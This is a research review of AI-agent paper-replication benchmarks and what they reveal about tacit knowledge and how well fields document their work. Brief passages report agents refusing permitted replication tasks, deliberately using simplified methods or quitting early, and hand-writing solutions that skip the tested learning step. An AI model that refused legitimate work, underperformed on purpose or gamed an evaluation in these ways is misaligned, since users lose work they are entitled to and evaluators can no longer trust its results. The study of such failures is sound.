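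Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, proposed a standard that does not change with each new model. They count a research record as sufficient if a capable enough agent could reproduce the main claim from the record alone, even if no existing agent can. They also had a language model compare 8,921 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics with the text of the papers. The model classified 45.4% of the requirements as fully specified, 50.2% as partly specified, and 4.4% as not addressed. Missing hyperparameters made up about a quarter of the gaps.

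Labelling the text this way prevents a better replicating agent from making a paper look more complete. But it also counts omissions that any competent reader would fill correctly, whereas PaperRepro's definition counts only those that stop the agent. Researchers could usefully combine the two by first labelling the gaps in a set of papers, then testing which ones agents of different strengths fill correctly.

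Defining tacit knowledge relative to an agent avoids a problem in Collins's account. He wrote that cycling is "not quite so tacit after all" because a robot might balance by following a formula. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of his book, objects that what a robot can do should not change what a human cyclist knows. Under PaperRepro's definition, the robot's ability doesn't change what the cyclist knows, because each has its own set of decisions. The disadvantage is that any measurement then describes an agent and a paper together, and separating them requires a statistical model of ability.

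The definition also leaves out every decision that the agent cannot settle at any level. For example, the authors may have removed some bad data by hand and never told anyone which. Knowing what they removed is tacit knowledge in the ordinary sense, and among the hardest to replace, but it belongs to none of the three kinds. A paper with no related code and no surrounding community could appear to have less tacit knowledge than one from a busy field because there are fewer places to find what it omits, even though this makes the omissions harder to fill for anyone hoping to revive an abandoned line of research.

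### Debugging and the cyclist

In Collins's scheme, somatic knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives the example of a patient whose rash depends on antibody levels she cannot sense. A machine that measured them could make that knowledge explicit.

This example offers the best defence of PaperRepro's terminology, because an agent cannot work out by reasoning alone how a neural network will behave in training and has to run the program to find out. But what it learns is usually an instruction such as "scale each stretch of data separately", which it can apply immediately. If the paper being replicated had included that instruction, the agent would not have needed the experiment. Balancing a bicycle is different, because a beginner cannot learn to do it from an explanation alone.

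The knowledge the authors left out is therefore relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls such knowledge tacit "for no deep reason". The position of the TEA laser's capacitor was another example.

The collective category fits PaperRepro's notes no better. Collins held that no method we can now foresee could make collective knowledge explicit, but the notes are written text, and one model can use notes that another model made. They are much closer to the economists' codebook.

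Nearly everything PaperRepro recovers is thus relational knowledge, sorted by where an outsider can find it. This sorting is still useful. If the missing details are in related code, archiving that code would preserve them. If an agent can find them by experiment, a newcomer mainly needs computing time. If they emerge only from replicating many papers, someone could do that once and publish the notes.

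Collins now locates the limits of language models elsewhere. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in conversation within closed groups of experts, which the models cannot or do not currently access. Their main example is a group of gravitational-wave physicists who decided not to follow up a professionally written paper, partly because they had never heard of its author or journal and its style struck them as cranky. Replication tests don't require this sort of judgement, because someone else has already chosen the paper.

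### Three neighbouring areas

Recommendation, time series and graph learning overlap a good deal. Many recommendation methods use graphs, and the same kinds of neural network appear in all three areas. Researchers in these areas also publish a lot of code, so PaperRepro had plenty to borrow. Every test paper also needed an official implementation to compare the agent's result with.

The developers also supplied the datasets and a working software environment, which removed one of the hardest parts of working from a paper. Liu and colleagues found that the text fully specified only 5.4% of the requirements about obtaining data.

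Collins and Thorne use the term "hypernormal science" for fields where researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason why machines should not contribute to such fields. The areas in this test seem fairly close to this, since a typical paper proposes a new model and compares it with older ones on standard datasets. PaperRepro's small gap is therefore compatible with Collins's views, and a poor guide to how agents would do in a field where researchers still disagree about methods.

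The developers chose recent papers to reduce contamination, but this only partly worked. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.5's training data runs to August 2025. About two-thirds of the test papers the developers list are dated August 2025 or earlier, and at least three first appeared online in 2024. Contamination is unlikely to explain PaperRepro's lead, because all six systems used the same model, but it could have made the papers look more complete than they are.

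## Astronomy and social science: deciding whether the paper or the agent failed

When an agent fails to replicate a result, the paper may have left something out or the agent may have made a mistake, and the failure alone does not show which. The most common mistake in *RECLAIM* was rebuilding a method without checking the result, which leaves both possibilities open. Several other research groups have tried to find out why agents fail.

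### Thirteen papers from Nature

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work through thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. All thirteen had public data and conclusions that astronomers broadly accept, so a mismatch was unlikely to mean that the paper was wrong. The team processed each paper twice, using different language models, and a human expert reviewed the problems. They counted a paper as ambiguous if an outsider could not reproduce the published number from the public materials without making a choice the paper left open. Eleven of the thirteen were ambiguous.

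Some of the gaps they list are straightforward. A paper on the large-scale structure of the universe divides the sky into angular bins but does not state how many. It also gives the number of simulations as 330 in the main text, but as 1,000 and 200 in two parts of a figure. A paper on a black hole in a star cluster searches a grid of possible values without giving the grid's limits or step size.

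Other items on the list are weaker evidence. Some come from faulty text extraction, which left the agents unsure whether "1,0243" meant 1,024 cubed. For one paper, one of the two rounds had only part of the main text. Several items are complaints that a paper does not state how close a replication must come, which nobody needs to know to do the analysis. Wang and colleagues did not count unconfirmed items as confirmed, but their list does not show which items made each paper ambiguous. They also did not test whether the open choices in these papers changed the results, so fewer than eleven may have been underspecified in ways that affected the results.

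### Twelve sizes for one group of stars

They did run this test on another paper, a 2022 study by Hans-Walter Rix and colleagues of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study reported that these stars are spread around the centre with a typical scale of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (about 8,800 light years). The agents confirmed in every run that the stars cluster towards the centre, but they could not match the published numbers. When they followed the selection rules in the text, they got nearly 30,000 stars, whereas the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000.

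The team identified three choices that the description of the method seemed to leave open:

- which stars to include (three options);
- whether to leave out the sky close to the plane of the galaxy (two options);
- whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements (two options).

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. The team specified all twelve before running any. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one analysis, using the correction and the whole sky, gave about 2.70. If the agents had run only one of the other eleven, the mismatch could easily have been mistaken for an error in their code.

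The one match is weak evidence of what the original authors did, because twelve results spread over 1.37 kiloparsecs are on average about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, and one would probably have landed near 2.7 anyway. The range is more informative because it shows how much results can differ between defensible readings of the same paper.

### A correction that the agents read but did not use

Astronomers can work out a star's distance from its parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes around the Sun. More distant stars shift less. The Gaia space telescope measures parallaxes that are slightly too small, and the Rix paper gives a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. The correction hardly changes the distances calculated for nearby stars, but it matters a lot near the centre of the galaxy. A star with a measured parallax of 0.105 milliarcseconds would seem to be about 9.5 kiloparsecs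 away without the correction and 8.0 with it.

The agents had read the correction and could run the later calculation without trouble. But the paper does not repeat the correction as a step in that calculation, and the agents did not realise that it affected the calculation until the twelve results showed how much it mattered.

Whether the paper is to blame for this failure depends on the reader. The failure did not come from a missing fact or a coding error. Wang and colleagues suggest that an experienced astronomer might have made the connection by intuition. If so, this part of the paper was complete enough for its intended audience. In the economists' terms, the knowledge was in the codebook, but the agents did not recognize that they needed it.

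An experimenter could distinguish a missing fact from an overlooked one by giving the agent a hint that points to the relevant passage but adds no information. If the agent then succeeds, the text contained what it needed. Here the hint would not have been enough, because applying the correction still leaves six of the twelve analyses unresolved, and the team could not reconstruct the authors' selection of stars from the text. The agents had overlooked information in the paper, but the paper had apparently also omitted some that they needed.

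It is unclear how much this shows about language models in general, because the study's reporting is unfinished. Its methods section has the note "to be completed at submission" in place of the models' names, their settings, and the number and dates of the runs. A similar note replaces the link to the code. A stronger model might have noticed the correction, but nobody can check this without knowing which models missed it.

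### Social science without the authors' code

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) chose 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced using the original code. This ruled out in advance the possibility that a replication failed because that code didn't produce the published numbers. Some of the papers, however, came with only part of their data.

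The agents never saw the papers. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods and made blank copies of its results tables, which the agents had to fill in from the data. Since the agents did not know the published numbers, they could not copy them or keep adjusting their code until its output matched, as PaperRepro's debugging loop could.

The most common numbers in the tables were regression coefficients, which estimate the strength and direction of the association between two quantities. Among seven combinations of model and scaffold, the best three got the sign of the coefficient right about 85% to 91% of the time. The worst got it right 75% of the time, not far above the 68% from always guessing "positive". For the best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, over 80% of coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence interval, meaning within 1.96 standard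 errors of the published value.

These percentages leave out the coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best agent left about 14% of all coefficients blank, so it got the right sign for roughly 78% of the full set and landed within the original confidence interval for roughly 70%. Both tests are also fairly lenient. An imprecise original estimate has a wide confidence interval, so quite a different analysis can produce an estimate inside it. Even the most successful agent reproduced only about a quarter of the tables almost exactly.

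Contamination does not seem to explain the agents' success. In a separate test on ten papers, two agents did about as well on the five published after their training data ended as on the five published before, though ten papers are too few to be sure.

Effort explains some of the difference between agents. The best and worst agents both ran GPT-5.4, but in different scaffolds, and the best took more than twice as many actions as the others. So some of the weaker agents' failures must have been avoidable with the same description and the same model.

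### Tracing an error back to its source

For tables that an agent reproduced poorly, Kohler and colleagues had a language model look for where a detail was lost. It compared the authors' code with the paper, the paper with the extracted description, and the description with the agent's code. If the authors' code contains a step that the paper omits or contradicts, the paper is at fault. If the paper includes the step but the description does not, the extraction was faulty. If the description includes it but the agent did something else, the error is the agent's. The model recorded missing data separately.

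It attributed the largest share of the discrepancies to the papers and the second largest to the agents. For the strongest agents, the share attributed to the agent was fairly small.

However, the number of faults attributed to the papers also depended on the agent. One dataset coded Democrats as 200, which the paper did not mention. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode guessed 200, while Claude Code guessed 100 and got a worse result, so the same gap caused an error for only one agent. Better agents guess right more often, so researchers who look for gaps only where agents failed will find fewer of them as agents improve. To find the rest, they would also have to check the successful programs for choices that the paper did not specify.

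The labels are not very reliable. When people checked a sample, they agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were real, but they confirmed the stated source for only 33 of those 49. They were unsure about ten and rejected the other six. The share blamed on agents also changed when Claude, rather than GPT-5.4, assigned the sources. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports a similar problem, with experts agreeing only moderately with an automatic evaluator about the detailed reasons for agents' failures.

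It is fairly easy to see that two programs differ, but to decide whether the paper or the agent failed, someone has to judge what a reasonable reader would have inferred from the paper.

Variation between runs also makes it harder to tell whether the paper or the agent failed. Kohler and colleagues had two agents each attempt 20 of the papers three times. Between runs of the same agent working from the same description, 25% to 32% of the coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. As in AutoExperiment, this variation could come from guesses at what the text leaves open or from random slips.

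Some failures are clearly the agent's fault. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark of astrophysics papers, describes agents that gave up early or deliberately used a simplified method even when their instructions contained the complete procedure. As a control, researchers could give an agent the full procedure for some of the papers and measure how often it still fails. That rate would help them estimate roughly how many of its other failures are unrelated to gaps in the text.

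### Lost data and unshared files

When a replication fails, often neither the text nor the agent is the main problem. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 papers based on a large US cancer registry, along with the data but no code, and checked 2,190 claims. The agent failed to reproduce 420 of them, for the following reasons.

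| Cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable, or apparently revised since publication | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent's error | 48 | 11.4% |
| Analysis not fully specified | 47 | 11.2% |
| Approximation of software the agent could not get | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause unclear | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected error in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |

The registry dropped Detroit from its regular releases in 2022, so researchers can no longer use current files to recreate the exact patient groups in some older studies, no matter how clearly the papers were written. For a newcomer trying to resume the work, lost data can be as much of an obstacle as a vague description.

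The same study gives a reason to test for specific numbers rather than general conclusions. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also gave two agents only the research question and the data for each paper. The central conclusion was compatible with the published one in all 39 reports that the researchers could compare with a paper. The agents may have remembered some of these papers, many of which are highly cited. But if an agent can reach the right conclusion without a description of the method, reaching it is poor evidence that the paper's description was complete.

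Human teams also had trouble with data. In the psychology study by Brodeur and colleagues, teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The share they could not reproduce even partially rose from 9.0% to 37.3%. The articles were the same in both cases, so differences between papers cannot explain the fall, although starting from raw data is more work.

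Much of the fall may be due to missing files rather than poor descriptions of how the authors cleaned the data. The raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of the articles, and the cleaning scripts for the same percentage. If full reproduction from raw data was possible only for articles with all their raw data, the teams succeeded with about 61% of those, close to their rate with the final datasets.

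Kohler and colleagues likewise gave their agents the least processed data available, but without any of the authors' scripts. The agents therefore often had to redo the early steps from a written description, which is harder than repeating a final analysis on prepared data.

Clear instructions were associated with much better results in the psychology study. The teams fully reproduced the results from the final data for 14 of the 16 packages with a clear README, compared with 14 of 29 with an unclear one and 11 of 22 with none. An unclear README seems to have been no more useful than none. The groups are small, though, and authors who write clear instructions may also be more careful with their code.

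### Asking agents to list what is missing

Researchers can ask an agent to read the material and list the problems, rather than infer gaps from failed replications. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,149 machine-learning papers with code on GitHub, where programmers share code and users can report problems with it. Users had reported 7,553 problems that hindered reproduction of these papers.

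The agent gets the paper and a copy of the code but cannot run anything or go online. It predicts which problems users would report and lists the most likely first. Another language model then compares the top ten with the problems users reported.

On 280 papers from a 2026 conference, GPT-5.5 in Codex exactly identified at least one problem that users had reported for 59.7% of the papers. The figure rises to 89.7% if the benchmark also counts related findings, such as one that names the right evaluation program but the wrong fault in it. The agent exactly identified 25.4% of all the problems users reported for these papers.

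These rates probably understate how good the lists are, because users do not report every problem. Li and colleagues looked at 89 papers where users had reported a single problem and the agent's top finding did not match it. They found concrete evidence for a plausible problem in every case. They also tested whether agents would keep reporting a problem after someone had fixed it, and this happened for at most 3.5% of the papers. That test does not count false alarms about anything else, but in three sets of code with no user reports, only one of the agent's 18 findings had no support at all.

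A paper looks more complete when a stronger agent replicates it, but less complete when a stronger agent lists its gaps, because that agent should notice more of them. This is another reason to combine the two methods, by first listing a paper's gaps and then checking how an agent fills them.

When listing likely problems, the agents were worse at predicting crashes late in a run and programs that finish but give the wrong numbers, since these problems often appear only when someone runs the code. The benchmark also measures the released code more than the paper's text. Without the paper, the agent still found a related problem for 87.6% of the papers, only about two percentage points fewer than with it. Papers without released code, for which the text matters most, have no such user reports to check a list against.

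A list of gaps can also include details that the paper specifies. The astronomy team counted the parallax correction among the choices the method left open, although the paper gave its value.

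## Comparing replication rates between fields

A lower replication rate by agents in one field than in another shows that its researchers write down less of what they know only if the two sets of tasks are about equally hard in every other respect. Most studies so far cover a single field. Nadgir and colleagues added physics and engineering tasks to CORE-Bench, but these were reruns, which provide little evidence about a paper's text. Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to a comparison because they test the same agents on papers from several areas.

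### Antennas, optics and molecules

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at UniPat AI released in October 2026, has 93 tasks, each built around one claim from a different paper. The papers come from twelve research areas:

- *Radio engineering* (21 tasks): antennas; surfaces that scatter or absorb radio waves; and filters.
- *Optics* (49 tasks): integrated photonic devices; photonic crystals; optical surfaces and gratings; optical computing; and resonators and tunable devices.
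- *Other areas* (23 tasks): computational chemistry, computational materials science, computational biology, and robotics.

The agent gets the paper, the scientific software needed for the work, and a specification of which experiment to reproduce and what evidence to submit. It submits its code with one script that runs everything. The evaluators then delete any results the agent has saved, copy the code into a fresh environment without internet access, and run the script. Only the output of this rerun counts, so the agent gets no credit for copying the published numbers from the paper into a results file.

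The hidden rubrics contain 3,168 criteria in three stages. Modelling criteria cover whether the agent set up the right physical system, execution criteria cover whether the simulation ran properly, and validation criteria cover whether the results support the paper's claim. Programs check criteria such as units and tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges those that need interpretation. A task counts as fully reproduced if its weighted score exceeds 90%.

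The two GPT models ran in Codex and the other eight in Claude Code.

| Model | Mean score | Fully reproduced, of 93 | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11 | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
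| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5 | 64.4% | 61.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 7 | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

Seventy-one of the tasks were not fully reproduced by any agent. Of the 304 runs that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 passed 90% overall. When a run looks right at every step but still gives the wrong result, the cause could be a gap in the paper or a subtle mistake. On a task about a smartphone with eight antennas, for example, GPT-6 Astra defined a critical length but never used it in its model, and the antennas did not perform as published.

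### Fifty points between two areas

The ten agents' average score ranged from 34.1% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84.3% for computational materials science. This gap would be strong evidence that materials scientists document their work better if both areas' papers were equally representative and equally hard to simulate.

First, these averages come from only five filter tasks and four materials tasks. Replacing one average materials task with one on which every agent scored zero would lower the materials mean by 21 points.

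The tasks also involve different kinds of work. Judging by their titles, the materials tasks cover standard properties of well-known substances, such as the surface energy of aluminium. Researchers have calculated these many times, and an agent has probably read about the usual procedure in many places besides the assigned paper. A paper on a filter, by contrast, presents a new device whose shape the agent has to rebuild from drawings and a list of dimensions. One wrong or missing length can shift the frequencies that the filter lets through.

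Software may also help explain the low filter scores. The filter task that Wu and colleagues released runs in HFSS, a commercial simulator, while the released materials task runs in Quantum ESPRESSO, which is free and open source. Language models have probably been trained on far more scripts for Quantum ESPRESSO. Lack of computing time is a less likely explanation, since the filter task allowed agents 48 hours on 32 processors and the materials task allowed only seven hours on eight.

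Before a task was admitted, a domain expert had to build a working version of it, and two other experts reviewed the task. So a specialist could apparently build a working simulation from the filter papers, perhaps with some help from outside the text. This suggests that much of what the agents lacked was a radio engineer's training, although a specialist may also fill gaps in the papers without noticing them.

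Refusals may also cause differences between fields. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the 93 tasks and Fable 5 refused 13. In those cases, the developers scored a submission from Opus 5 instead. Without this substitution, any area where a model's safeguards often cause refusals would have looked badly documented.

### One figure in one hour

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 graphics processor to run the experiment and draw the figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful small version it can.

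Of the 310 tasks, 242 come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The other 68 come from papers that apply AI to science, in areas such as weather forecasting and materials. An AI judge compares the agent's figure with the original, inspects the code, and scores the attempt on five criteria, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent cheated.

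Papers on language models were the hardest for the untrained agents, and papers on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest. The science papers were generally harder than the machine-learning ones. The topics fell in much the same order of difficulty for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the other baseline agents. This consistency is evidence that the topics themselves differ in difficulty, but agents trained on similar text would also tend to find the same topics hard.

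Every agent did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is because models' training data contains less about recent work, and because recent experiments use more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down to run in an hour. Neither cause is related to how well the papers are written. The same causes may account for some of the difference between topics, because nearly all research on large language models is recent and much of it uses a lot of computing power.

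Scaling an experiment down also takes judgement that can't be found in the paper, since its authors never ran the smaller version. Four of the original authors reviewed attempts to reproduce their figures, and one complained that the agent had probably picked too easy a problem.

### Faraday

The main purpose of Replica was to train an agent called Faraday. Falck and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and gave it Codex as a tool for writing code. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with the judge's scores as the reward. Codex at first ran a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 mini, but they switched it to GPT-5.5 late in the training and kept GPT-5.5 for the tests. Before training, the small model with Codex was the weakest agent they tested. Afterwards it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks.

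The first of those figures overstates Faraday's ability, because Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks. On the science tasks, which it had not seen, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's. Faraday's scores also cannot be used to compare the two groups of papers, since training on one group would make that group look better documented.

Some of the improvement came from following the paper more faithfully. One figure tests whether skills that an agent called Voyager learns while exploring help it with new tasks. Faraday ran the exploration and then tested the skills. In its best attempt, Claude wrote the skills by hand, including ones that solved the new tasks. It scored lower because it skipped the learning that the experiment was designed to test.

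In a post, Inherent (2026), the company behind Faraday, reports that Faraday's lead over other agents was especially large in meta-learning (training models to learn), structural biology and materials science. Faraday also struggled less than the other agents with recent papers. The gaps between fields, and between old and new papers, therefore depend partly on the agent. If they depended only on the papers, they would stay roughly the same with a better agent, at least until scores approached the maximum.

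Falck and colleagues do not treat Faraday's failed replications as evidence against the papers. In several cases Faraday failed even though they were confident the original result was sound and honestly reported.

### Astrophysics with the authors' help

*ReplicationBench* covers only astrophysics, but its developers avoided several of these problems by working with the papers' authors. It contains 111 tasks from 20 papers. These authors wrote most of the tasks, supplied data, and decided how close each answer has to be to count as correct. The developers chose papers whose main results take less than six hours to compute, and removed the published answers from the text.

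Even so, the best of the 2025 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 22%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same on PaperBench, 21%, but this does not show that astrophysics and machine learning are equally well codified, because the astrophysics score came from a newer model. The grading also differs. PaperBench gives partial credit for code that never produces a correct result, whereas an astrophysics task earns credit only if every number is within its tolerance. One astrophysics task requires the positions of three peaks in the masses of black holes, each with an upper and a lower bound, so one wrong number out of nine fails the task.

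Details missing from the papers are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the task instructions often add information that the paper lacks. The instructions for one of the hardest tasks give the force formula and the steps of the calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also typically stopped after about 40 minutes, although it had six hours. Its success rate rose to 39% when the developers counted the best of several attempts, so it could do many tasks that it did not do reliably.

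The developers also measured how often the models could answer from memory, by taking away the tools for running code and making the models guess. The models got between 2% and 8% of the answers right, so remembered results can account for only a modest part of the scores. Repeating this test in other fields would show whether models remember one field's results better than another's.

### What else differs between fields

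The table shows how far each benchmark controls for six explanations of a low score other than poor codification.

| Explanation | PaperBenchX | Replica | ReplicationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar specialised software | Partly: installed, but different between areas | Partly: common libraries installed | No: specialist packages caused some failures |
| Data that outsiders cannot get | Yes: supplied | No: agents may have to find data online | Yes: supplied, including private data |
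| Too little computing time | Mostly: an expert's version had to finish within the limits | No: one hour for every paper | Mostly: only papers with modest needs |
| A stricter target | Partly: an expert sets tolerances for each task | No: the judge decides what is close enough | Partly: authors set the tolerances |
| A worse rubric or judge | Partly: two experts review each task | Partly: compared with human rankings | Yes: compares numbers directly |
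| More of the field's code in training data | No | No | Partly: tests for remembered results, not code |

A "yes" in the table means only that the problem is smaller within that benchmark. One area may still have stricter targets than another, because an expert who sets a tolerance for an antenna and one who sets a tolerance for a protein have no common scale.

Replica's judge is a particular concern when comparing fields. Falck and colleagues compared it with human experts on ten tasks, chosen because the judge and a simpler version of it disagreed on them. The rank correlation between the judge and the experts was only 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts did not agree much with each other either (0.30). All ten tasks came from machine learning, so the study cannot show whether the judge is equally strict about science papers.

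Training data is probably the hardest influence to remove. Wu and colleagues keep 81 of their 93 tasks secret, which protects the rubrics and reference solutions, but a model may still have been trained on the original papers and code. Fields also publish very different amounts of code. In economics, Schwartz and colleagues had thousands of packages from five journals. A model trained on such a collection will have learned the field's usual practices, which it can use even when it is given only a paper's text.

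For another purpose, Falck and colleagues had a language model rewrite ten tasks, once with a different dataset and once with a different claim, which makes remembering the published result much less useful. Giving agents both the original and rewritten tasks in several fields would show where memory helps most, provided the two sets were equally difficult. Another problem is that nobody knows in advance whether an invented claim is true.

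However, the software and training data available in a field also partly reflect how codified it is. A field that publishes most of its code has written down more than one that keeps its code private, and Quantum ESPRESSO contains much of what materials scientists know about doing electronic-structure calculations. A higher score in such a field may correctly show that an outsider could get further with the available documents, even if the individual papers are no clearer. The comparison is misleading only if someone attributes the difference to the papers' text.

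Authors may also leave out details on purpose. For example, the developers of some of the biological AI tools in the UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) may do so to protect commercial value or prevent misuse.

The way developers select papers for a benchmark can hide differences in how codified fields are. PaperBenchX used claims that its experts considered reproducible, and *ReplicationBench* required authors who were willing to help. Suppose nine in ten papers in one field are complete enough to use, but only one in ten in another. A benchmark that takes 20 usable papers from each could give both fields the same score.

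The number of papers that the developers reject, and their reasons, might therefore be more informative about a field than the agents' scores. The developers of RECLAIM similarly sorted a random sample of conference papers by what the authors had released. To compare fields, experts would have to screen a random sample of papers from each one and record separately which they rejected because the text was incomplete and which because the experiment was too expensive.

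## Separating the agent's skill from the completeness of the paper

Even with random samples of papers from two fields, an agent's score would depend on its skill, the difficulty of the experiments and how much the papers leave out. Exam designers have a similar problem, because a mark depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They handle this with item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates ability and difficulty on one scale.

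### A model borrowed from exams

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. This difference is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted this model to AI agents' results on 17 benchmarks. They warn that a task's estimated difficulty may absorb other things that affect success, such as whether the task is feasible at all and how familiar it is to the agents. For replication, it helps to split difficulty into two parts:

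log-odds of success = ability − engineering difficulty − gap

*Engineering difficulty* is the work that remains when the agent knows exactly what the authors did, such as installing a simulator or writing a long program without mistakes. The *gap* is the extra difficulty caused by what the paper leaves out.

The model fitted in *CWE-bench* (2026), a computer-security benchmark, predicts that the strongest group of agents, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, will solve the median task 77% of the time. It predicts 61% for a middle group and 42% for the weakest. The strongest and weakest groups are therefore about 1.5 log-odds units apart.

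### What the authors' notes add

Suppose one paper has an engineering difficulty of 3 and no missing information, while another has no engineering difficulty but a gap of 3 from missing information. Any agent given only the papers is equally likely to replicate either one. Testing more agents would give a better estimate of each paper's total difficulty, but would not show how much of it comes from engineering and how much from the gap.

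A similar problem arises when researchers try to separate how much of an agent's ability comes from its language model and how much from its scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but 93 of the 111 models had been run in only one scaffold, which made the two effects hard to separate. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, scaffolds accounted for 14%.

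An experimenter has to change either the gap or the engineering difficulty without changing the other to separate them. Giving the agent the authors' notes changes only the gap. If the notes supply everything the paper omits, the gap disappears and the log-odds become ability minus engineering difficulty. Subtracting the log-odds without the notes from the log-odds with them then gives the size of the gap. The agent's ability cancels out, so in principle weak and strong agents should give the same result.

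This works only if the notes contain the missing information and nothing else. Code, for example, also reduces the engineering the agent has to do. In CORE-Bench, a Dockerfile raised GPT-4o's score by about 1.6 units, but the agent never had the paper's text, so the Dockerfile could not have filled a gap in it. The gain from the authors' code will therefore usually exaggerate how much the text lacks. A short list of the decisions that the paper omits is better, and PaperBench's addenda are fairly close to this.

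Notes can also be incomplete. The builders of the TEA laser did not know which of its features mattered, and authors may likewise omit a choice they made without thinking. The gain then measures only the part of the gap the authors noticed.

### Two invented agendas

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that all papers within an agenda are equally hard. An agent replicates 40% of the papers in each of two agendas, A and B. With the authors' notes, it replicates 45% of A's papers and 75% of B's. A second agent is 2 units stronger.

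| | Paper alone | Paper and notes | Gain in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A, first agent | 40% | 45% | 5 | 0.2 |
| Agenda B, first agent | 40% | 75% | 35 | 1.5 |
| Agenda A, stronger agent | 83% | 86% | 3 | 0.2 |
| Agenda B, stronger agent | 83% | 96% | 13 | 1.5 |

For agenda B, the log-odds are ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 without notes and ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 with notes, a gap of 1.5. Adding 2 to each gives the stronger agent's log-odds, 1.59 and 3.10, or probabilities of 83% and 96%.

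The two agendas look identical to anyone who tests only from the papers, but they need different help. Agenda A's experiments are simply hard to carry out, so a successor would need skill and computing time. Agenda B's experiments are fairly easy for someone who knows the details, so a funder should pay the researchers working on it to write those details down before they leave.

The gains from notes differ between the agendas by 30 percentage points with the first agent and by 10 with the stronger agent. The difference shrinks because an agent that already succeeds 83% of the time has little room to improve. Using log-odds corrects for this in principle, but makes the estimate much noisier. If attempts are independent, a study with the first agent would need about 80 papers from each agenda for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, and a study with the stronger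 agent would need about 220. Testing the same papers with and without notes should reduce both numbers somewhat.

The choice of scale can change which agent seems to gain more from added material. Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents with and without the paper on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 social science tasks in which agents rerun the authors' code. With the ten impossible tasks excluded, access to the paper raised Claude Code's success rate from about 93% to 96% and that of OpenAI's Codex from about 60% to 64%. Codex gained more in percentage points, but Claude Code gained more in log-odds, about 0.6 against 0.2. The gains were only six tasks per run for Claude Code and eight for Codex, so neither ranking is secure. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

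### When strong agents fill the gaps

A strong agent can often guess what the authors did, so a gap in the paper hinders it less than it hinders a weaker agent. The example assumed that a gap hinders every agent equally.

If the stronger agent could fill half of each agenda's gap without help, it would replicate about 85% of agenda A's papers and 91% of agenda B's from the text alone. Agenda B would then look better documented, even though its gap is much larger. The notes would raise its score by only about 4 points, to the same 96% as before.

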